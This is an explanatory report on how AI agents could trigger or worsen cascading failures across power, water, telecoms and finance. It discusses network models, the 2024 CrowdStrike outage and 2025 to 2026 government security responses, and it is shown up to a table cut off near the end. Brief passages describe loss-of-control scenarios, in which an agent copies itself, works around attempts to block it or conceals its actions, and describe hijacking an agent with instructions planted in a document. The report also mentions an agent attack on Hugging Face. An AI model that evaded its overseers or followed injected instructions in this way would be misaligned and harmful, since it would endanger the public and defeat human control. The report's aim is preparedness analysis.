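# AI agents and cascading infrastructure failure as a national defence and emergency-preparedness problem

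## What is an AI agent, and how does an infrastructure failure cascade?

An AI agent is a program that uses an artificial-intelligence model to choose and carry out actions on computer systems, over many steps, with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain computer networks, including some that belong to utilities, hospitals and banks. Governments have therefore begun to ask whether an agent could start a failure that spreads from one essential service to the next, and how they would respond if one did. The question draws on computer security and on the much older engineering study of how failures spread between power grids, water systems and telephone networks. These two fields developed separately.

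### The basic terms

When a flight is cancelled, a chatbot can advise the traveller, while an AI agent can open the airline's site, compare the alternatives, pay for a new seat and move the afternoon's meetings. The agent's software passes a goal to the model, which outputs an action, such as running a command or filling in a form. The software executes the action and returns the result, and the process repeats until the model marks the job as finished or somebody stops it. How much damage a mistake can do depends largely on which systems the agent's account can reach and which steps need a person's approval.

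Older automation, such as a timer that opens a valve at six every morning, also acts without human intervention, but its designer fixed the action in advance. The builder of an agent sets the goal and the tools and leaves the sequence of actions to the model, so nobody can list beforehand everything the agent may do.

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's safety or economy. *Modeling and simulating critical infrastructures and their interdependencies* (Rinaldi, 2003) gives as examples the electrical grid, oil and gas, telecommunications, transport, water and banking. The United States lists 16 such sectors. A town's waterworks counts, as does the food supply as a whole, but a single bakery does not.

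Inside that waterworks, one computer starts a pump when the storage tank runs low and another prints the bills. The pump computer is operational technology, which runs physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. The billing computer is ordinary office technology. If it crashes, the utility loses money, but a wrong command to the pump can burst a main or leave the taps dry. Utilities try to keep the two kinds of computer apart, but engineers like to watch pumps from their desks and suppliers like to service them remotely, so the two are often more connected than the network diagram shows.

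A cascading failure starts in one part of a system and spreads to the parts that depend on it, then to the parts that depend on those. For example, a lorry breaks down at a junction, the queue backs up to the junction behind it, the buses there stop moving, and a hospital shift starts late. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a faulty or compromised component, not because one brings down the next. If every electronic lock in a hotel has the same flaw in its clock software, for instance, all the doors might fail to open on New Year's morning. Engineers call it an escalating failure when one breakdown makes an unrelated one worse, as when a flooded road delays the crew on its way to a burnt-out transformer.

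### Accident, hostile use and loss of control

An agent could play a part in such a failure in three ways, and a hypothetical water utility can illustrate all three. The utility gives an agent the job of tidying its computer accounts.

In an accident, the agent does harm that nobody intended. For example, it deletes an account that no person has used for a year, but which the pump controller uses to report the tank level. Once the staff notice, they stop the agent and restore the account.

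In hostile use, a person with bad intentions directs the agent. An intruder may run their own agent to search the utility's network for a way in, or hijack the agent the utility already trusts by planting instructions in a document it will read. In either case, the adversary can adapt when the defenders respond.

Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI system, whether or not anyone intended it. In this case, the staff cannot stop the agent because it has copied itself elsewhere, works around their attempts to block it, or has concealed what it is doing.

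These categories overlap. An attacker's agent may go further than the attacker wanted, and an accident that runs long enough, with nobody able to stop it, starts to look like loss of control. The categories are still useful because the remedies differ: narrower permissions and better testing for accidents, defence and deterrence for hostile use, and containment for loss of control. For the town without water, the distinction hardly matters at first, because an empty tank has the same consequences whatever the cause. Those consequences follow from how the town's systems depend on one another.

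### Four kinds of dependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) provides the usual classification. The paper's examples are still the clearest available, and Penn State World Campus reprints the central passages for a course on health-care planning.

One system physically depends on another when it needs the other's material output. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to bring coal, and the railway needs the station's electricity, so the two are interdependent. A household's dependence on the grid is one-way.

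Digital dependence ("cyber" in the 2001 article) means that a system's state depends on information it receives over a network. Grid operators in a control room read the positions of distant breakers from a screen, and the railway's dispatchers track their wagons in much the same way. If the data link fails, current still flows and trains still run for a while, but the operators and dispatchers can no longer monitor or control them. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly cite the 1998 failure of one telecommunications satellite, Galaxy 4, which cut off service to most pagers in the United States, including doctors' pagers.

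Geographic dependence comes from physical closeness alone. For example, a power line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same road bridge. The line, the cable and the traffic overhead don't depend on each other, but a fire on the bridge cuts all three at once. This is a common-cause failure in which the shared component is a place.

The article calls the remaining class logical dependence. Organisational dependence is a plainer name, since the link runs through people's decisions. When petrol gets cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the motorways jam, although nothing in the petrol supply has physically affected the motorways. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, place this class at the level of management: purchasing, staffing, continuity plans and prices. A bank that closes its branches because a neighbouring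 bank has gone offline passes on a failure in this way, though no cable connects the two. An AI agent that orders supplies or draws up rosters would also work at this level.

Organisational dependence is also the class that analysts measure worst. Petit and Lewis, both at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, complained that assessments seldom include it and file it under "human factors" when they do. The tools of the time dealt with physical, digital and geographic links and could begin to anticipate the first step of a cascade. Their complaint is ten years old, but better software does not remove the difficulty they describe, which is that no diagram of connections shows a precautionary shutdown or a run on petrol stations. A model that omits these decisions may understate how far a failure spreads, or overstate it, because people also improvise repairs.

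### How far one failure travels

A little arithmetic shows why some failures stay small and others do not. Suppose that each failure causes, on average, m further failures. One initial failure then leads to m failures in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. The expected total, counting the first, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), for m below 1.

The total is 2 when m = 0.5 and 10 when m = 0.9. It rises fastest as m approaches 1, reaching 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. When m is 1 or above, the total in this simple model grows with every round, without limit.

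Most cascades stay small, but a few are very large. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9, which is a reasonable model when there are many separate chances of a further failure and each is small. Then about 41% of initial failures cause nothing further, while the total number of failures in a cascade has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. A long run of harmless incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, since a system with m at 0.9 would produce many of them. Even at m = 1.5, under the same assumption, about 42% of cascades die out by themselves.

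The formula overestimates the total number of failures in a real grid. Real networks are finite, so a cascade eventually has nothing left to break, and two failures may "cause" the same third one, which the formula counts twice. The formula also leaves out repairs and load shedding, in which operators deliberately cut off some customers so that demand falls to what the remaining power stations can supply and the rest of the grid stays up.

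Another omission has the opposite effect. The formula treats m as a constant, but Dobson, in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, defines a cascade by the way each failure weakens the system and makes the next one more likely. When a transmission line trips, its current moves onto neighbouring lines, which then run closer to their limits. So m may start well below 1 on a cool evening with spare capacity and rise above 1 after the third or fourth line trips. The formula helps explain why a small change in fragility can matter so much, but it is a poor tool for forecasting the size of a particular blackout.

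### Why two networks can collapse abruptly

Mutual dependence adds a further danger. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), a short paper in *Nature*, is the standard account. It models two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. For example, A could be power stations and B the communication nodes that control them. Each node in A depends on exactly one node in B, which depends on it in return. The power station can't run without the control signal, and the communication node can't send that signal without the station's electricity.

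The cascade starts when a random fraction of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them. Losing those nodes breaks A into separate clusters. Under the model's assumptions, only the giant cluster, the one that spans the network, still works. The nodes in the smaller clusters fail, and so do their partners in B, which breaks B into clusters of its own. Because B is wired differently from A, this damage cuts off a different set of nodes, whose partners in A then fail. Damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

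For the simplest kind of random network one can see in a line or two why the end is sudden. Call the average number of links per node k, the fraction of nodes that survives the initial blow p, and the fraction that still works at the end P. In a single network, a node works if it survived the blow and has a link to the working cluster, which gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

In the coupled pair, a node needs a link to the working cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other network. The bracket therefore appears twice:

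P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

As the damage grows, P can shrink smoothly to zero in the single network, but in the pair either a large working cluster survives or none does. This is because P is squared in the pair. When P is small, its square is far smaller, so each round leaves less of the cluster working than the one before, until none is left.

Buldyrev and colleagues put the tipping point for the coupled pair at p = 2.4554/k, compared with 1/k for a single network of the same type. Here p is the fraction of nodes left after the initial failures, and k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, a single network keeps a spanning cluster until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair fails at about 39%. Just before that point roughly 31% of the pair's nodes still work, and just beyond it practically none do. The drop is perfectly sharp only in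 an infinitely large network, but in simulations with between 1,000 and 64,000 nodes it grew steeper as the networks grew. The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* drew the same contrast between gradual breakdown in an isolated network and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

Many real networks have a few hubs with many links and a large number of nodes with only a few. Such a network withstands random failures well on its own, because they seldom hit a hub. The researchers were also surprised to find that, when coupled to another network, it becomes more fragile than a network with evenly spread links, because a hub in A may depend on a poorly connected node in B that fails early. A design that is robust for one utility alone can therefore be the wrong one for two utilities that depend on each other.

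How much of this applies to real infrastructure is open to dispute. The paper opens with the blackout of 28 September 2003, which cut power across most of Italy, and illustrates the model on a map of the Italian grid and its communication network. The positions on the map are real, but the researchers assumed the dependences between the networks, tying each internet server to the nearest power station. The model also includes only connections, not the flow of electricity, so it cannot represent the overloads that began the Italian blackout, when lines carrying imported power through Switzerland failed one after another. It also leaves out batteries, spare control links, repair crews and islands that keep themselves running, such as a hospital with a generator.

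The model can include some of this. Buldyrev and colleagues note that a node may depend on several others, or that a dependence may run in only one direction. A review with almost the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), covers pairs of networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. When that share is low enough, the networks collapse gradually rather than suddenly. This is probably the most useful part of the theory for a planner. Batteries at a telephone mast, or a pump that a worker can start by hand, reduce the damage at one site and also remove a dependence through which damage could have spread back.

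### One loss of power, followed outward

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel from industry, state and local government and universities, advised the US president. In 2018 it concluded that the country was not prepared to respond adequately to a power outage "exceeding prior events in severity, scale, duration, and consequence" (quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis, 2018). The council considered an outage that comes with little or no notice, lasts for weeks or months, and forces water, communications, transport, health care and finance to run in a degraded state. It deliberately spent little time on possible causes, which makes its report useful here, because the chain of failures it worried about would be the same after a storm, an attack or an agent's mistake.

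In the first minutes of a power cut, little seems wrong except that the lights are out. Hospitals, telephone exchanges and data centres switch to generators, and mobile masts run on batteries. Water still comes out of the tap because gravity feeds it from tanks on high ground.

Communications begin to fail early in a power cut. Many mobile masts have batteries that last for hours rather than days, and they begin to shut down just when the network is busiest. Grid repair crews and everyone who has to order diesel need working phones, so losing the network makes power harder to restore.

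Water tanks then empty, because treatment plants and pumping stations need a lot of electricity and those without generators stop as soon as the power fails. As pressure in the mains falls, hydrants weaken and dirty water can seep in through cracks. The utility has to tell people to boil their drinking water, but people with electric stoves can't do so without power. Sewage pumps stop too, and sewage backs up first in low-lying streets.

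By this time everything that still works runs on diesel, and fuel becomes the main bottleneck. The pumps at filling stations are electric, as are many at the depots where tankers load. Hospitals, water plants, telephone companies and police forces may each have a sensible contract for emergency deliveries, only to discover that they have signed with the same few suppliers, whose drivers are also looking for fuel. Backups that looked independent on paper then depend on the same suppliers, which adds a common-cause failure to the cascade.

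Banks protect their central computers well, so balances are unlikely to vanish. Payments are more likely to fail at cash machines and card terminals, which need local power and a data line. Shops that can take only cash soon run short of change, and many close. Payment failures also cause small organisational problems in the fuel supply, for example when a tanker driver cannot pay for a meal or a motel room.

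Hospitals depend on all of these systems. Their generators can run for as long as diesel is delivered, but dialysis and sterilisation also need clean water, deliveries of oxygen and medicines need passable roads and working telephones, and nurses need petrol to get to work. Meanwhile, hospitals can expect more patients than usual, including people who depend on electrical equipment at home.

Some of the links form loops. Gas-fired power stations need gas, and some of the compressors that push it through the pipelines run on electricity. To restart a dead grid, stations have to communicate, using equipment that the grid normally powers. These loops make a three-week blackout different in kind from a three-hour one. Most of the buffers (batteries, tanks, stored diesel, cash in tills) easily last three hours, but in a three-week blackout they run out within days of each other.

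### One fault in many places at once

On 19 July 2024, millions of computers failed within a couple of hours, and none of them brought down another. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches business computers for intruders and runs in the innermost part of Windows to do so. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reports that the company sent out a defective content update that day, a type of file that helps Falcon recognise malicious software. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed to a blue error screen, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

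*The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. That percentage understates the disruption because few people have CrowdStrike's Falcon software at home. Its customers are organisations that can afford it and feel they need it, so the fault hit airlines, hospitals and government agencies, which TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* lists among the worst affected. Microsoft attributed the breadth of the disruption to the number of critical services that ran the software.

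If n components fail at the start instead of one, the expected total in the earlier formula becomes n/(1 − m), ignoring overlaps. A common-cause failure can therefore be large because n is high, even when m is close to zero, whereas a cascade from a single failure is large only when m is high. In July 2024 the crash did not spread from one computer to another, but it did set off a cascade through organisational links. Delta Air Lines' crew-scheduling system was in disarray, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, long after other carriers had largely recovered.

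Backups offer less protection than people expect when the same fault can reach every machine. If two servers each fail on one day in a hundred, independently of each other, both fail on the same day once in ten thousand days. If both receive the same automatic update, the chance of losing both on the same day can rise towards one in a hundred. A second server helps when a disk wears out, but not when a bad file reaches both machines in the same minute. The same would apply to an agent product that thousands of firms had installed. The first thing to establish about any wide outage, including those of November 2026, is therefore whether the failure spread from system to system or reached them all from one source. Operators need buffers and the ability to cut links to contain a failure that spreads. They need variety in what they install to limit a shared fault, and suppliers who try an update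 on a few machines before sending it to all.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but recovery took far longer because the affected machines could not start up to download the correction. GeekWire described how someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a stripped-down state of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless their administrator found a way to automate it. Encrypted disks first needed a recovery key, which some firms had stored on servers that were also down. On 25 July, six days after the crash, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that more than 97% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. Recovery took this long even though nothing was physically broken, the cause was known within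 hours, the supplier was cooperating, and the power stayed on throughout.

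## Why do governments now treat agent security as a defence matter?

CrowdStrike's faulty file came from a known supplier that wanted to fix the problem. Governments now also plan for failures that begin with software under an enemy's control or under no one's. In this debate, "defence" usually means that intelligence services watch for the threat, security agencies tell operators how to prepare, and emergency plans provide for it. It rarely involves soldiers. Between February 2025 and December 2026, official intelligence assessments, security guidance and emergency plans began to cover AI, though few of them deal with agents directly.

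### How AI entered the security documents

The earliest of these documents is a civil one. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national emergency response plan to replace that of 2005. The state news agency Xinhua published the full text as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The phrase "AI security" (the Chinese word for security also means safety) appears in it once, in a list of things that ministries and local governments should monitor for early signs of trouble. The list also includes the weather, infectious disease, critical infrastructure, unusual financial movements and data security.

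The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order. It does not list AI in any of these categories, but it lists cybersecurity incidents under accidents, and the Cyberspace Administration coordinates the response to them. An agent that shut down a waterworks would presumably count as a cyber incident or an industrial accident. China has therefore made AI something to monitor but has not recognised it as a type of disaster. Two general provisions would still matter in a cascade. Officials must expect one emergency to set off another, and they should raise the response level quickly for unlikely but extreme events.

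The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (March 2026) mainly covers threats expected within the next year. Its chapter on AI, which does not mention infrastructure, calls it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and recommends careful engineering to limit the risks of autonomy in military and intelligence work. A separate chapter on cyber threats lists the states and criminal groups that can disrupt American infrastructure, but does not mention AI.

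Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate when she presented the assessment on 18 March that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She also said that people had to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Her only cyber example involved hostile use by people rather than loss of control. It was a data-extortion campaign of August 2025, in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions.

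The 2026 US threat assessment differed from earlier ones mostly in emphasis. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared it with the 2024 and 2025 assessments and found AI far more prominent, as a force that shapes every other threat, while disinformation had almost disappeared from it. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, read it as a document about geopolitical competition, with AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. On that reading, the intelligence agencies worry at least as much about losing the lead in AI as about the damage AI might cause.

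In June 2026, a House homeland-security subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models, agentic AI and AI coding tools were changing "critical infrastructure resilience". The witnesses included Sandra Joyce, a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). On 22 June, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. In March, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, had raised another concern, AI's effect on "cognitive warfare", meaning the manipulation of opinion.

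The UN Security Council had discussed AI since 2023. Speakers at its open debate in September 2025 stressed misuse and weaponisation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. On 23 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies warned the Council about their own products. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that people could "lose control of the future to AI". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called managing AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The briefing did not commit any state to anything, but it put loss of control before the UN body responsible for international peace and security.

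On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA). In the text published by the NSA, the three agencies disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. They judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers pointed out that the agencies did not identify the cryptography or set a timetable.

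On the same day, the NSA used stronger language elsewhere. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency calling the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, explain that this separate advice had a different audience, mainly classified and military networks. Some of the secrets on these networks must be protected for decades, and adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Many readers missed the distinction, and experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* had to explain that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

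This statement relates to agents indirectly. The three agencies expect the new capabilities to spread to criminals and hostile states, and named infrastructure companies among those that must prepare. Computers also use cryptography to check that an update comes from its supplier. An attacker who could forge that proof could send a harmful file to thousands of machines at once, deliberately causing a common-cause failure like the accidental one of July 2024.

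### The case for the defence framing

People who work on infrastructure have described the danger from agents more concretely than these documents do. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers, who study infrastructure security at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, give an example in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026). They point out that an agent with authority to change equipment settings at a power utility could fail, exceed its authority or fall under an adversary's influence. In the extreme case, they write, the operators would be unable to restore power, heat and telephone service. The argument for treating this as a national defence matter rests on five premises, some of which support it better than others.

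The first reason is that harm can spread faster than people can respond. Nguyen writes in *Scaling Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that cybersecurity long relied on a safeguard nobody had designed, which was that an analyst or engineer would notice something odd and stop to ask about it. Companies are now automating the reviews and approvals where this used to happen. Intruders also move quickly. ExecutiveBiz cites a CrowdStrike report that put the average "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and their move to another system, at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

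Water tanks and batteries still give operators hours to respond, so a fast intrusion does not always cause an immediate blackout. The CrowdStrike failure also showed that the problem is not unique to AI. The argument about speed is strongest for the digital stage of a failure and for faults that reach many machines at once. It most directly supports automatic cut-offs and tight limits on what an agent may do alone, which a utility can put in place without help from a defence ministry.

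The second premise is that suppliers may have too little financial reason to prevent outages. Suppose an outage would cost the public $1 billion, while the supplier's contracts limit its own liability to $10 million. A $20 million safeguard would reduce the chance of the outage from 5% to 2.5%. The public's expected loss would fall by $25 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the supplier's expected loss would fall by only $250,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard unless an outage would cost it more than $800 million in lost customers, damages and reputation. Cilluffo and Sellers similarly praise AI developers for voluntarily pausing some work but refuse to rely on such restraint. This is a sound argument for government action, but it applies equally to oil spills, which governments usually deal with through liability law, compulsory insurance and inspection.

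The third premise, that most infrastructure is in private hands, depends on the country. In the United States, private companies own most of the power lines, telephone networks and banks, while local governments own many of the waterworks. The federal government therefore tends to persuade companies, and the December statement is largely about "engagement" with companies that have a responsibility to keep their services safe. China's emergency plan gives duties directly to State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, and lets officials requisition private property. Both countries have still brought AI into their security planning, so private ownership cannot be what makes it a security matter, though it does affect whether a government can give orders or has to bargain.

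The fourth premise has the best evidence behind it. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers used stolen passwords and administrative tools already installed on the machines, which made them hard to tell from ordinary staff. The agencies thought the choice of targets did not fit normal spying, and concluded that the group was preparing to reach operational technology and disrupt it during a crisis or a war. China denies involvement.

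The cyber chapter of the 2026 threat assessment describes the same practice, "pre-positioning", without naming Volt Typhoon. Two analysts from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, writing in The National Interest (2026), complained that the assessment hedged on specific hostile operations already under way. In a reply, OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* called such complaints an almost annual ritual and defended the restraint. Neither side doubts that hostile states seek this kind of access. But Volt Typhoon established its footholds through patience rather than speed, years before capable agents existed, so utilities would need to find and remove these intruders even if AI made no further progress.

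Agents could let more groups attempt such operations. ExecutiveBiz reports that in July 2026, suspected Chinese operatives attacked Taiwanese government systems using teams of openly available agents, giving each team its own targets and techniques. The attack also affected at least seven energy companies. The reported damage was compromised accounts and stolen personnel records, not a loss of power.

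The last premise is that deterrence does not work on software that no state directs. Deterrence means threatening someone with something to lose, and an agent outside its operator's control has no territory to bomb or bank account to freeze. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no hostile government to threaten. The premise is true, but it weakens the case for a military response as much as it strengthens it, because retaliation is one of the main things armed forces can offer. Governments must instead rely on making systems hard to break and quick to restore. They can still deter people, such as a developer who skips a safety test or a criminal who releases an agent, but courts and regulators are better suited to that than armed forces.

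A better reason to involve defence institutions is that a government might retaliate against the wrong party. In the first hours of a blackout, officials who know about Volt Typhoon may have no way to tell whether they face China, a criminal gang or a runaway program, and a wrong guess could do more damage than the blackout. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei asked the Security Council for a similar system among all countries. A regulator cannot run such a system alone, because it requires intelligence about who caused an incident and contact between governments that may be close to conflict.

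The case for public action is strong, but much of it would justify action by a regulator or a court as readily as by a defence ministry. Dealing with foreign footholds and the danger of mistaken retaliation requires intelligence services and, in some cases, armed forces, but that does not show that these institutions should be in charge.

### Secrecy, incumbents and neglected maintenance

Treating agent security as a defence matter changes who may know about it. According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the White House's science office is helping to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, and outside researchers cannot check the results. The Five Eyes agencies gave a timeline of months, but CyberScoop noted that their statement did not specifically cite any secret sources or methods for it, so readers had to take the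 timeline on trust.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the December statement had named a weak cipher before operators replaced it, attackers would have known where to start. Supporters of a security-led approach have also proposed ways to share more information. *After Mythos*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes making the intelligence director's office a hub for information about AI risks that would pass warnings to federal agencies and industry at suitable levels of classification. Cilluffo and Sellers want independent evaluators inside the AI companies, free to publish their safety findings with only narrow exceptions for confidentiality. The second proposal would help a small waterworks more, because it may have nobody with the security clearance to read a classified warning.

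Emergency powers raise a related worry. China's plan allows officials to seal off areas, suspend work and "guide" public opinion in emergencies of every kind. American practice is milder, but the government has already used national-security tools against a domestic AI company. The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* reports that the State Department decided on export controls for Anthropic's most advanced model. Cilluffo and Sellers would go further and let designated authorities limit or temporarily suspend dangerous work until independently reviewed evidence supports resuming it. They see the evidence requirement as a check on this power, but it also places the burden of proof on developers, because uncertainty could not automatically count as permission. Some uncertainty always remains, so officials would have wide discretion over when a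 suspension ends.

Security rules can also favour large companies, since much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a firm's size. If evaluators, secure premises and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million pays 20%. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a practical version of this objection. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that his company used a Chinese model while responding to the July attack because comparable American tools were more restricted, and that he concluded the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because his company distributes open models, but the episode shows that restrictions meant for attackers can hinder a defender. Cilluffo and Sellers reply that the rules should follow the risk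 a system poses, whether its model is open or closed. That would help small firms with low-risk products, but not those that want to compete at the frontier.

The objection about money is that a dramatic threat attracts funds that would do more good if spent on ageing pumps, missing backups and unpatched computers. Nguyen comes close to this view, although he takes the danger seriously. He argues that technology mandates and new regulators will not solve the problem. Instead, he wants companies and agencies to list the security assumptions their systems rely on and check which ones no longer hold. The National Cyber Director would run the federal part of this audit, with six months to complete a first inventory.

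The defence framing has produced some ordinary advice. In December the NSA advised replacing old encryption, and isolating and monitoring any system that could not be fixed straight away. Operators should have been doing much of this anyway, and a warning from a security agency may help them get the budget for it. New spending can reasonably be judged by whether it would still be useful if the next failure came from a storm or a bad update. Spare generators and manual controls clearly would be, while a classified benchmark would not, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

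### The same fear, opposite policies

People who agree that AI is a matter of national security still disagree about whether to develop it faster or more slowly. On 22 September 2026, the day before the company heads spoke at the Security Council, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said America was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added, and promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. A week later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls.

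The company heads drew almost the opposite conclusion. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. According to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*, Altman said that beating a competitor was no excuse for rash decisions, and that AI companies had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was less willing to leave that decision to the companies. He told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices" the companies had made.

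Supporters of either policy can cite the 2026 threat assessment, which calls for human control of AI and, in the next paragraph, presents moving first as an advantage. Whether control or speed matters more depends on where the danger comes from. If the main threat is a hostile state gaining better AI, a pause at home gives that state time to catch up. Cilluffo and Sellers caution that a Chinese developer who reached a dangerous capability first might give no warning. But moving first offers no protection if the main threat is a system that its own developers cannot control, because the accident would then happen at home.

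Trump's claim of a large lead supports caution at least as well as speed, because a country that is far ahead can pause more easily than one that is barely ahead. The stronger argument for speed is in the December statement, whose signatories regard the widespread use of these capabilities as inevitable. If they are right, a pause by American companies would only delay the danger, and the value of the pause would depend on how much infrastructure the country repaired in the meantime.

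To address the fear of falling behind, Amodei proposed common tests for dangerous capabilities and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. These checks would make a joint slowdown less risky, but they have to work between governments that do not trust each other. Cilluffo and Sellers want the United States to lead and also to pause when risks outpace safeguards, but they do not explain what it should do if pausing would mean losing the lead.

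## What could autonomous agents add to a cascading failure?

Storms, bad updates and ordinary automation already cause cascading failures, and agents could make them larger and faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the research charity Cooperative AI Foundation, predicts three changes as AI systems take over people's work in networks. Networks can have far more members because software is easy to copy. These members exchange information and act faster than people do. More systems also become connected, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of system.

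In the simple formula for a cascade, each failure causes m further failures on average. More copies of an agent can raise the number of initial failures, denser connections can raise m, and faster action leaves people less time to reduce m. None of these mechanisms is entirely new, and engineers have a remedy for each, though every remedy has a drawback.

### Action faster than review

Suppose a telephone company lets an agent manage its servers, and a faulty sensor reports that one of them is overheating. The agent shuts that server down, and its traffic moves to the neighbouring servers. Those heat up, and the agent shuts them down too. A technician would probably stop after the second or third shutdown and ring a colleague. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 300 actions in the ten minutes a technician might need to read the alert, log in and stop the agent.

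Speed makes a cascade larger when m, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is above 1 and people have to cut the links to stop it. When m is below 1, the expected total is the same whether the failures take a minute or a week. As an illustration, suppose m is 1.2 and operators need 30 minutes to cut the links. If each round of failures takes ten minutes, three rounds pass in that time and the expected total is about 5. If each round takes one minute, 30 rounds pass and the expected total is about 1,400.

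The usual remedy is a cap on how much an agent may change in a given time, which works even if nobody yet understands what is wrong. Requiring a person to approve every action offers limited protection, because a technician who receives 300 requests in ten minutes will soon approve them without reading them. But a cap can also do harm by delaying urgent actions, such as when a grid that is losing power stations has to cut off some customers within seconds to save the rest. The limit should therefore depend on the action. The telephone company's agent might be allowed to start spare servers without any limit but have to wait between server shutdowns.

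### Many agents with one weakness

Thousands of agent products run on models from a handful of companies. If an unusual input makes a model give a wrong answer, every agent built on that model may give the same wrong answer to that input. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the US policy group ARI, warns that a flaw in one model can spread in this way to the software built on it. Switching to another developer's model may not remove the weakness, because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, developers train their models on much of the same data.

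A shared weakness does widespread harm only when something triggers it in many places at once. The trigger could be a supplier's notice to all its customers, a particular date, or a change to the model itself.

Shared weakness also undermines safeguards that look independent. Suppose a water utility has one agent that proposes changes to pump settings, another that reviews them, and a third that watches the pumps and reverses anything dangerous. Each fails to catch a bad change 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same bad change once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001). But if 10% of each agent's failures have a cause that disables all three, that cause alone lets through one bad change in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

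More generally, if p is the chance that one safeguard fails and c is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is

cp + [(1 − c)p]³.

The following figures are illustrative and use p = 1% throughout.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three safeguards fail about once in |
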